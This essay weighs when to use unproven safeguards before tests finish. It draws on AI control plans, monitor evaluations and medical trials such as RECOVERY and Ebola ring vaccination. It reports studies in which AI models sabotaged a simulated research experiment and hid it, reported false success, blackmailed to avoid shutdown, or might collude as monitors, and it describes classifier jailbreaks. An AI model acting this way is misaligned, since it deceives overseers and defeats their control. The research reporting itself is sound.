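Shah and colleagues planned for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They were very unsure when it would arrive but found it plausible by 2030. They therefore wanted "anytime" measures, which a developer could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary, so they concentrated on methods that fit easily into how companies already train and run models.

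The plan has two lines of defence against a misaligned model, one that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. The developer first tries to train the model to behave well. In case that fails, it also limits the model's access, records its actions and monitors it, as it would with an employee who might be working against the company. A cheap monitor checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable, more expensive one.

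OpenAI defends releasing models in stages on the assumption that developers can learn from small failures. DeepMind accepts that approach for many risks but rejects it for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because developers cannot safely wait for one to happen and then correct the mistake. A developer must therefore prepare safeguards against such harms before it has clear evidence of the danger.

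DeepMind proposes testing safeguards in advance with "control evaluations". A red team trains or instructs a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous act, and the developer checks whether the safeguards stop it. A good result is convincing only if the red team's model is about as good at evading safeguards as a real misaligned model would be.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI abilities will not improve greatly in a single step. If they are right, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and find mistaken assumptions before the next. But the assumption doesn't limit how quickly generations follow one another. If AI speeds up AI research, several could arrive within months. Developers could still test at each step, but they would have much less time.

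For now, a developer can often argue that its model is incapable of causing severe harm. Shah and colleagues warned that this argument might soon stop working, and that the case for safety would then depend much more on safeguards. They called their approach a research agenda with many open problems, and said that slower work, such as applying formal mathematical methods, still deserved investment.

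### Having AI do the alignment research

If AI can do most expert work, it may also be able to do safety research. In Hobbhahn's default scenario, a company withholds its most advanced model from the public and has it do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, then uses the results to make the next model safe. Shah and colleagues, citing a 2022 statement, describe automated alignment research as OpenAI's focus. They treat automation as a way to speed up their own research, not as its main aim.

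But somebody has to check the results. If people do all the checking, most of the speedup is lost. If checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it, people who would have needed 100 years to do the research would need ten years to check it. If AI does the checking, the company must already know that the checker is competent and honest, which is part of what the research was supposed to establish.

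Some results are easy to check. A program can verify a formal mathematical proof, and developers can try a new monitor against known attacks. It is much harder to check a claim that a training method will keep a more capable future model honest, because nobody can test that model yet. A paper making such a claim could look convincing even if it were mistaken or deliberately misleading.

DeepMind's partial answer is to have AI help people judge AI. For example, a developer could train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge, who would then only have to follow the criticism instead of finding the flaw. This fails if both copies have the same blind spot, if they cooperate, or if a false criticism can sound as convincing as a true one. Hobbhahn observes that one study of such debates used data with almost no relevance to safety. Such a study can show that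 the method works in principle, but it gives little evidence that the method would help people judge safety research.

Shah and colleagues say that a developer relying on AI monitors must consider that the monitors may also be misaligned and choose not to report bad behaviour. Such cooperation is a practical concern, because the joint attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can work together in ways their developer did not intend.

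*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes a simulation that tested how AI models might behave as alignment researchers. Each of 12 models played an agent on a fictional research project whose records showed that the agent had objected to an experiment the team was about to run anyway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11. In one of those 11 runs, it reported success and admitted what it had done only after the project leader asked very specific questions. The other 11 models together hid an unauthorised action in 1 of 220 runs.

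The researchers had searched for situations that would produce failures, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these rates do not show how often the model would sabotage ordinary work. The model also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. But a company that automated its safety research would face the same problem as the fictional project leader, who could not have discovered the sabotage from the agent's summary alone.

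People could break the circle gradually by thoroughly checking a weaker AI that is unable to do much harm, then using it to help check a stronger one. Each step depends on the one before, so an undetected fault could pass from one generation to the next. Developers would need enough time at each step to look for such faults.

### Evidence on three current safeguards

#### Reading a model's written reasoning

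Developers already use monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called such monitoring promising but possibly fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

In May 2026, AISI concluded from a review of research and 25 expert interviews that oversight methods largely worked well on existing systems but that their foundations were likely to erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have since found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. A monitor that passed its tests on last year's models therefore needs to be tested again on newer ones.

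#### Training on principles and stories

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail to avoid shutdown in fictional scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train such behaviour out of older Claude models. They measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in simulated scenarios.

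Researchers first trained a model on situations similar to the test. About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on almost three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

The test score had become an unreliable surrogate endpoint, because training close to the test lowered the score without reducing misbehaviour on separate automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky, since it can remove a warning sign without removing much of the problem. Anthropic had used this kind of training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

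Training on less direct examples carried over better. In one set, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This set worked as well on the test as the largest set of direct examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on it did best overall on an audit. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

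The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They suspect that earlier safety training had left gaps, and that models filled them with ideas about AI from their original training text, including science fiction. In support of this, one older model misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

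These results come from Anthropic's own models, and the audits are simulations too. Anthropic says it has used the methods, along with other improvements, to train its newer models. In a combined 100 runs of the simulated research project, five of those models never hid an intervention, but they acted without permission in 39 runs. Lynch and colleagues did not test which training caused either result. By the rule of three, finding no hidden interventions in 100 runs is still compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and that limit applies only to this scenario.

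#### Character training

Developers also try to give a model a stable character, hoping it will behave well in situations its training never covered. Lindsey writes that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the failure of training on examples close to the test. The results of training on advice and stories show that some training can carry over further, but not that it will carry over to every situation that matters.

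In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Both judgements can be right, because a safeguard that works on today's models may fail on models with new abilities.

### A safeguard switched on early

Urgency can also be a reason to add safeguards early. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, before establishing that the model needed them. Anthropic's tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said such questions take longer to settle as models approach the danger level, so it acted without waiting for a definite answer.

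Anthropic had not finished its test of the danger, but it had already tested a central safeguard considerably: a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous material. According to the company, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, though the prototype refused too many harmless requests. In a public trial of a later version in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels of the challenge.

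If the model was dangerous, people could have died while Anthropic waited for proof. Unnecessary safeguards would have used some computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, but Anthropic could have relaxed them later. The case for acting early was therefore much stronger than the case for injecting healthy people with an untested vaccine.

That comparison assumes Anthropic would have released the model anyway. If it would otherwise have waited for the tests to finish, the safeguards also let it release Claude Opus 4 while the model's danger was still uncertain.

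Anthropic continued to test its classifiers after release, partly by paying outsiders who found ways past them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that found weaknesses at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes held between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, and it set the goal partly because existing tests could not imitate the most sophisticated attackers. Even so, the company deferred some testing and then did it.

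### Is an imperfect layer better than none?

People usually defend unproven safeguards by arguing that some protection is better than none. Korbak and colleagues accept that reading a model's reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, but they say the same of every other known method of oversight, and so recommend combining it with others. If a monitor stops 60% of dangerous actions and nothing else changes, the developer is clearly better off with it.

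Adding a second monitor helps most if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose that each monitor misses a share p of dangerous actions, and that r is the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, 5.5% do. If the monitors always fail together, 10% do, and the second monitor adds nothing.

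Hobbhahn recognised this problem. He wanted developers to have evidence that the safeguards they chose fail in different circumstances, and he proposed experiments to gather it. One would compare monitors that read a model's output with simple probes that measure its internal activity. To show with 95% confidence that two monitors together miss no more than 1% of attacks, testers would need to run about 300 independent attacks, with at least one monitor catching each. Both monitors would have to face the same attacks, because separate tests do not measure how often both fail at once.

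Some safety measures may well fail for the same reason. AISI identified more than 20 ways oversight could weaken and warned that they could compound. For instance, a model that recognises tests could make the results of both its pre-release audit and a test of its monitor look better than they should. AISI also warned that some of this weakening could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

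A safeguard can also lead developers to take more risk. If a monitor stops 90% of dangerous actions but the company runs ten times as many agents because of it, the expected number of dangerous actions that succeed stays the same. With 20 times as many agents, it doubles. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but developers did rely on safeguards to justify releasing several models in 2025.

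One commenter on Hobbhahn's post accepted that governments might not act in time but wanted a plan in which they did. Researchers would demonstrate dangerous AI abilities to officials, prepare for emergencies and develop ways to verify that countries were following international rules. The commenter thought the US government's reaction was hard to predict, and noted that it had sometimes taken up a security issue suddenly, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such a plan would depend less on technical safeguards, but it would rely on institutions and verification methods that are also largely untested.

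The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks much more time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align AI far more capable than people, even if AI speeds up their work. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants, so he thinks the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while countries negotiate one.

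Short delays by one company would provide little of that time. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days if its other research continued, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Lifland and Hobbhahn are answering partly different questions. Lifland asks how to make the risk very small, while Hobbhahn asks what a company should do if it would wait no more than three months, and he never claimed that his plan would be enough. If China refused an agreement and was determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Developers might then still have to rely on imperfect safeguards, though with more time to test them.

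## When is it better to act before a test is finished?

Lifland and Hobbhahn choose different plans partly because they assume different amounts of time before the danger arrives. But even if people knew when it would arrive, whether they should use an unproven measure would also depend on how likely the measure is to work, how much harm it would prevent and how much it might cause.

### A simple calculation

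Suppose that people can use a safety measure now or wait for a test that will show for certain whether it works. Four numbers matter:

- p is the chance that the danger arrives before the test ends.
- q is the chance that the measure works.
- B is the harm that a working measure prevents if the danger arrives early.
- H is the harm that the measure does if it does not work.

If the measure works and the danger arrives early, people who act now avoid the harm B, which they would have suffered while waiting. If the measure does not work, they suffer the harm H, which the test would have spared them. If it works but the danger arrives later, they gain nothing by hurrying, because they could have used it after the test. Assuming that the timing of the danger has no bearing on whether the measure works, acting now is better on average when:

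pqB > (1 − q)H, or p > (1 − q)H / (qB)

A safety measure might have a 30% chance of working and, if it works, prevent 100 units of harm, such as 100 deaths. If failure would do 40 units of harm, acting before the test is finished makes sense only if the danger is at least about 93% likely to arrive before then. If failure would do only 5 units of harm, a 12% chance is enough.

| Chance that the measure works | p needed if H = 5 | p needed if H = 40 |
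|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | Never worthwhile |
| 30% | 12% | 93% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 70% | 2% | 17% |

People can disagree widely about the date and still agree on what to do. Suppose one expert puts p at 30% and another at 80%. If the measure has a 30% chance of working, both should use it when H is 5 and wait when H is 40. Their disagreement matters only when the threshold lies between their estimates.

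A quick preliminary test may therefore be worth more than a better forecast. If good early results raise q from 30% to 50%, the threshold for the more harmful measure falls from 93% to 40%. Bad early results lower q, so people avoid a mistake.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out any harm from a measure that works, as Stallones's table of outcomes did in 1976. Suppose that a working measure still does harm S through side effects, and that the danger arrives early or not at all. The condition becomes pqB > (1 − q)H + qS. With q at 30% and both H and S at 5, the threshold for p rises from 12% to 17%. The change matters most for a measure that is certain to work. Under the first formula, people should use such a measure however unlikely the danger is, but once side effects are included, p must exceed S/B.

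False reassurance can turn urgency into a reason to wait. If people give up other precautions because they trust a measure that does not work, they suffer extra harm F when the danger arrives. This adds p(1 − q)F to the expected harm of acting. With q at 30%, H at 5 and F at 30, acting is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 39%. If F is 50, acting is never worthwhile, and the case for waiting grows stronger as the danger becomes more likely.

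It also matters how quickly people can withdraw the measure. Suppose that the 40 units of harm build up evenly over four years and the test ends after one. If people can withdraw the measure as soon as the test ends, it does only 10 units of harm, and the threshold falls from 93% to 23%. A company could withdraw a filter that quickly, but nobody can undo an injection, and regulators took years to withdraw Makena.

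That saving also depends on the test continuing. If early use drives away volunteers, as it did in American trials of convalescent plasma, the harm may continue because nobody discovers it. Future patients also lose the test's result. If that loss equals 10 units, the threshold for the less harmful measure rises from 12% to 45%. People in a hurry can easily overlook this loss because most of it falls on others later.

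### Does a crisis justify weaker evidence?

A crisis can raise p and B, but it does not make an untested drug more likely to work. Much of London and Kimmelman's argument depends on this point. In a statement quoted in *COVID-19 Treatments* (Simmons, 2020), they accept that a crisis poses exceptional challenges to health but say it is a mistake to think that drugs and vaccines become easier to evaluate. They think urgency and scarcity increase researchers' duty to coordinate their work.

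They set five criteria for studies in a crisis, which Contagion's *COVID-19 Is No Time to Sacrifice Research Integrity* (2020) describes:

1. Importance: the study addresses a major gap in the evidence and tests one of the most promising options.
2. Rigorous design: it has, for example, a suitable comparison group.
3. Analytical integrity: researchers plan the analysis in advance and keep to the plan.
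4. Full reporting: they publish the results completely, promptly and consistently with that plan.
5. Feasibility: they have a realistic chance of recruiting enough people and finishing while the result can still affect decisions.

The feasibility criterion allows somewhat for urgency, since even a perfect trial would fail it by ending after the epidemic. London and Kimmelman acknowledge that this criterion is in tension with the others, but they think researchers waste much of the time they have. When they wrote, 18 separate trials of hydroxychloroquine treatments in North America were enrolling more than 75,000 patients. If each of 18 trials has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding that a useless drug helps, there is a 37% chance that at least one will.

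They want doctors to join large trials instead of running small ones without control groups. They add that health authorities should publicise how recruitment for good trials is going instead of recommending treatments whose value is still unknown. Solbakk and colleagues are stricter and would allow no scientific or ethical shortcuts. They cite a British Medical Association report that lists the perception of an urgent scientific need among the risk factors for abusive research.

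#### When patients are dying

The case for acting before a test is finished is most persuasive when the usual treatment barely works. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, as many as 70% of patients died. In *Randomised controlled trials for Ebola*, Adebamowo, Bah-Sow and colleagues (2014) argued that it was wrong to randomly assign some patients to ordinary care while others got a treatment that might help. They pointed out that nobody had demanded this of the Western medical workers who received experimental drugs, and that none of the 17 signatories would have agreed to it for themselves. They also feared that such trials would destroy frightened communities' remaining trust in treatment centres.

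They still suggested testing, with different drugs tried at different sites and death rates compared with those recorded under ordinary care. Doctors could immediately adopt drugs with very large benefits, drop the useless ones and put the merely promising ones into randomised trials. Once two drugs had shown some effect, even in animals, researchers could randomly assign patients to one or the other, so nobody would receive ordinary care alone.

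*Ethics of randomized trials in a public health emergency* (London, Omotade and colleagues, 2018) summarises the conclusions of an expert committee that rejected the ethical objection to randomisation. The committee considered randomisation acceptable while informed experts disagree about which treatment is better, even if an individual doctor has a preference. It also thought the objectors had assumed without evidence that an early-stage drug was more likely to help than to harm. About 90% of new treatments never prove effective for any use. Researchers can find out whether an Ebola drug works only during an outbreak, because animal results are unreliable and infecting volunteers would be unethical.

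For a patient who is already ill, the danger has arrived, so p is 1. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of halving a death rate of 70%. Giving it to 100 patients would save 3.5 lives on average, but that gain disappears if the drug kills about 4 in every 100 patients when it fails. A toxic drug might well do that much harm to people weakened by Ebola, and doctors could not know without a comparison group. Differences in care could also mislead them. Foreign patients who received experimental drugs survived more often than West Africans, but many had also flown home to much better hospitals. According to London and colleagues, the foreign patients' survival helped persuade some communities that doctors had highly effective "secret serums".

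Even without a randomised trial, doctors could detect a near-complete cure by comparing the death rate of treated patients with past death rates. This comparison would be much less reliable for a drug that saved one patient in ten, because better nursing or milder cases could produce the same change. The case against randomisation is therefore strongest for drugs with very large effects, but doctors seldom know in advance which drugs will have them.

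#### How much error to accept

Andrew Lo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues ask how much evidence a regulator should require for each disease. A regulator can err by approving a drug that does not work or by rejecting one that does. By convention, an ineffective drug should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) say that such conventions came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product has very different consequences.

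Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat instead estimated the harm from each mistake based on the severity of the disease. They then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm, including harm to people who receive an ineffective drug during the trial. In the published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), they found that a regulator should accept a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of approving an ineffective drug for pancreatic cancer. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best figure was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

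Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks*, applied the method to epidemics. For a COVID-19 vaccine, they calculated a best error rate of 13.6% if 0.1% of the population was infected when the trial began and each infected person passed the virus to two others. Starting when only 0.01% was infected would give researchers more time and lower the best error rate to 2.3%.

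Their results for deadlier diseases depend heavily on which harms they counted. In one scenario with the death rates of MERS, the best vaccine trial had only seven people in each group, and an ineffective vaccine would pass it 79% of the time. They assumed that 40% of candidate vaccines work and that 90% of those would pass. Out of 100 candidates, the regulator would therefore approve 36 that worked and about 48 that did not.

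In this calculation, approving an ineffective vaccine hurts people only by making them less careful. Chaudhuri and colleagues set that harm at a fifth of an infection, or one five-hundredth of a death. They counted no injuries from the vaccine itself. They say their case for faster approval concerns treatments already known to be safe, but a trial of this size could not establish safety. Even if none of the seven vaccinated people suffered a particular injury, its true rate could still be one in three.

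They also recognise that regulators find it hard to withdraw an approved drug. They propose a temporary licence for urgent needs, which would expire after a year or two unless the evidence justified full approval. This would limit the harm from mistaken approvals if the maker collected the evidence and the regulator let the licence lapse.

Lo's work supports smaller trials and a lower pass mark for some diseases, but every version still includes a trial. It is also compatible with London and Kimmelman's call for a fair comparison and honest analysis, since a small trial can have both. When a disease is deadly, a regulator could accept a higher chance of error from such a trial, as long as everyone knew that chance.

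### The smallpox campaign of 2002–03

These methods all need some estimate of the danger. In late 2002 the US government feared that terrorists or Iraq, which it was preparing to invade, might release smallpox. The disease had killed about 30% of those infected before health workers eradicated it in the 1970s, and most younger Americans had never had the vaccine. On 13 December President George W. Bush announced that the military would vaccinate about 500,000 personnel, though he said the government had no information that an attack was imminent. Officials also hoped that nearly 500,000 health workers would volunteer for vaccination, followed by millions of emergency workers.

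There was little doubt that the vaccine worked, because health workers had eradicated smallpox with vaccines of the same kind. With q close to 1, the decision depended on p, on the side effects, and on how much more good vaccination would do before an attack than after one. In January 2003 Samuel Bozzette and colleagues published a calculation of this sort in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It favoured vaccinating health workers in advance unless an attack was very unlikely, but vaccinating the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely.

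The government gave no public estimate of the probability, so health workers had to judge it for themselves, and most declined the vaccine. Fewer than 40,000 civilians received it in 2003, less than a tenth of the target. Of these, 21, or about 1 in 1,800, developed inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it. The military had vaccinated about 450,000 people by the end of May and found 37 such cases. American doctors had not expected this, even though the vaccine had been in use for decades.

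Several vaccinated people also had heart attacks, some fatal, though investigators could not show that the vaccine caused them. In March the CDC told people with heart disease not to volunteer. In June its advisers recommended against extending the campaign to emergency workers. Vaccination had almost stopped by autumn. Inspectors found no smallpox weapons in Iraq.

A reasonable precaution often turns out to be unnecessary, so the absence of an attack does not prove that the campaign was a mistake. But officials would have lost little by keeping more of the vaccine in storage. The vaccine can still prevent or weaken the disease when given within about three days of exposure, so vaccinating a few response teams and preparing to vaccinate others quickly would have provided much of the protection. Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended a similar approach, preparing first and deciding separately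 whether to inject, after the pandemic feared in 1976 never came.

### How reliable are forecasts of dangerous AI?

Solbakk and colleagues distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from strict uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. The formula for acting early assumes p is known, but forecasts of dangerous AI are closer to strict uncertainty.

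*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, explains why nobody has a track record in predicting AGI. The arrival of AGI is a single event that, by the review's definition, had not happened by early 2026, so no forecast of its date could yet have proved right. Forecasters can show that they accurately predict test scores a year ahead, but that skill may not carry over to a vaguer question about a more distant date. AI researchers know the technology but have little training in forecasting, while skilled forecasters usually lack technical knowledge, and nobody has evidence about which expertise matters more.

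Older predictions about AI give little reason for confidence. The review cites a 2015 analysis of 95 forecasts in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of human labour was 2116. The first date was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before, and the second was 48 years earlier. Changes that large in one year suggest that the earlier answers were based on little firm knowledge.

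Some prominent forecasters have moved their dates back. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. Around the same time, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said AGI was "a decade away". Sarma and colleagues see these changes as a healthy response to evidence and note that both dates are still much earlier than the forecasts of 2050 or later that were common five years before. They consider the general shift towards earlier dates a fairly robust signal, but specific dates unreliable.

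Measurements of past progress are firmer evidence than guesses about dates. The review cites a 2025 METR study, which found that the length of research-like tasks AI systems could complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

But a trend in the length of tasks does not show when AI will be able to cause a catastrophe, and the rate may change. If progress became twice as fast, a danger three years away would arrive in a year and a half, before a two-year test could finish. According to the review, the most relevant warning of such a speedup is the amount of AI research that AI itself does, but AI companies hold the most informative data on it.

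Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around one date. They want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. For safety and security, they would assume the earlier plausible dates, because lacking the ability to test dangerous models when it is needed is much worse than building it too early. Such preparation has a low H in the formula.

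They also note the objection that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough. Badly designed rules could protect large companies from competitors or slow the development of useful defences, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. A planner who sets B very high must therefore estimate H with equal care, including small harms to many people.

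### Does an early danger make action more valuable?

People who expect AGI soon often add that work aimed at an early arrival does the most good, because few others are doing it and the risk is greater. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, disputes this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). It separates the probability that AGI arrives early (p in the formula above) from how much good an action would do if it did (B).

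Forethought compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, people have little time to train researchers, start organisations or spend money well. Faster progress also makes it harder to use weaker, trusted AI systems to restrain stronger ones. An urgent project may therefore achieve less than it would with more time, even though the need is greater.

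Preventing an AI takeover may also do more good if AI develops later. Forethought estimates that a future in which humanity avoids a takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if AI automates its own research by 2035 instead of 2027. The main reason is that a small group would be more likely to seize lasting power after a sudden, early change. Reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

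Forethought suggests that the best arrival date to plan for varies from person to person. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well do most good by preparing for AI to arrive early, which is also when detailed plans for using existing safety methods are most valuable. People with money to give may do more by preparing for a somewhat later date. Those trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover may do most good if AI takes more than ten years to arrive. Forethought calls its note rough, and its figures rest on debatable judgements, including how much worse the future would be if authoritarian governments had more influence over it.

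So a high p is not enough to justify using an untested safeguard. A company that rushes out a weak monitor because AGI may arrive next year should ask how much the monitor would achieve in that year. If it would prevent very little, the staff might do more good by testing a better one, even with a substantial chance of finishing too late.

### Deadlines that people create

When dangerous AI arrives depends partly on when people expect it, since AI companies decide how fast to build it. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented staff, which may speed up development. They compare this to Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving and became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep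 up with it.

A claimed race can work the same way. Suppose that two AI companies each have a safeguard with a 50% chance of working, and that B is 100 and H is 40. Using the safeguard untested makes sense only if p, the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the tests are finished, is above 40%. That chance is 20% if both companies wait for the tests and 60% if either speeds up. A company should therefore wait if it expects its rival to wait, but it can defend hurrying if it expects its rival to hurry. If each believes that the other is racing, both will race, and the early deadline will become real.

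Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University similarly warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet, because it could discourage cooperation and caution and so start a race.

Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a few, but the United States went on to build about a thousand new ones. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during most of that expansion, said in 1967 that the Soviet build-up that followed was partly a reaction to the American one.

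Some races are real, however. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model next month regardless, a company could not lower p by waiting. The company should therefore ask how much slowing down would delay each launch. It can delay its own for as long as it likes, but to predict the rival's, it has to find out whether the rival would slow down too, and it may learn little about that while both are speeding up.

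## How can testing be made faster without testing less?

A company that cannot slow its rivals can still look for parts of testing that take time without producing evidence. Doctors found several such delays during recent epidemics, and some doctors got clear answers within months while keeping a control group.

### RECOVERY: a simple trial in ordinary hospitals

The British RECOVERY trial, led by Peter Horby and Martin Landray at Oxford, tested several existing drugs on hospital patients with COVID-19. It began recruiting nine days after the researchers submitted its protocol, the plan for how the trial would run, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals joined between 19 March and 8 June 2020.

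*Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the design to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s. Its organisers minimised the work of enrolling a patient so that hospital staff could do it alongside their normal duties. RECOVERY did the same. According to *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, any hospital patient with a suspected or confirmed infection could join unless the doctor thought taking part would put them at significant risk. Researchers collected only essential data and took much of the rest from national health records.

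The trial's main outcome was whether each patient had died within 28 days. Doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. This might have biased a judgement about how ill someone felt, but it could hardly affect a count of deaths. Several drugs also shared one comparison group, which received only usual care, so the trial needed fewer patients than separate trials would have.

RECOVERY had its hydroxychloroquine result after 78 days. *Current COVID-19 treatments* gives the final figures: 421 of 1,561 patients on the drug died (27.0%), compared with 790 of 3,155 who received usual care (25.0%). The 95% confidence interval ran from a death rate 3% lower with the drug to one 23% higher, so a large benefit was very unlikely. In one New York study, about 810 of 1,376 hospital patients (59%) received hydroxychloroquine in March and April, according to *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine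 and chloroquine in COVID-19*. That is about half as many as took it in RECOVERY, but doctors had not assigned the drug at random, so the results could not show whether it worked.

Eleven days later, Horby and Landray announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among all patients in that comparison, 22.9% died on the drug and 25.7% on usual care. *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports a much larger benefit for patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it, or about 12 fewer deaths for every 100 people treated. Patients who did not need oxygen did not benefit. Slightly more of them died on the drug (17.8% against 14.0%), though chance could explain the difference. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that about a quarter of the patients were in this group, so doctors who knew only the average result would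 have given many people a useless or harmful drug.

A small trial would probably have missed the overall benefit, because detecting a difference of that size takes several thousand patients. *Randomized Trials Fit for the 21st Century*, a joint opinion by four heart associations, criticizes many other COVID-19 trials for having complicated protocols, measuring surrogates such as time to improvement, and being too small to give clear evidence about the outcomes that matter most to patients.

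RECOVERY's speed had some drawbacks. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that six other randomised trials of steroids found no difference in deaths, and that researchers stopped studying the question once RECOVERY published, so the evidence still depends heavily on one trial. Doctors also had to learn the best dose. RECOVERY later tested higher doses and found that they harmed patients who needed oxygen but no help with breathing, a finding restated in *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*. The trial could answer this second question because it had kept running. Countries without a national health service or shared records would find the design harder to copy.

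### Ebola: vaccinating now or three weeks later

In Guinea in 2015, the World Health Organization and its partners tested an Ebola vaccine that had protected monkeys. Using a method from the eradication of smallpox, the team responded to each new case by listing the person's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, who together formed a "ring". Many people would not have accepted a placebo during the epidemic, so the team randomly assigned each ring to vaccination immediately or after 21 days. Everyone eligible could have the vaccine, and the delayed rings served as a control group for three weeks. Because the team recruited people where the virus was spreading, the trial needed far fewer participants than one that recruited from the whole population.

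Researchers counted only cases that began at least ten days after random assignment, because people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work. They found no such cases among vaccinated people in the 51 immediate rings, and 16 cases in seven of the 47 delayed rings. If the vaccine had done nothing, the chance of all seven affected rings falling in the delayed group would have been about 0.5%. In July 2015, after an interim analysis, organisers ended the random delay and vaccinated later rings at once.

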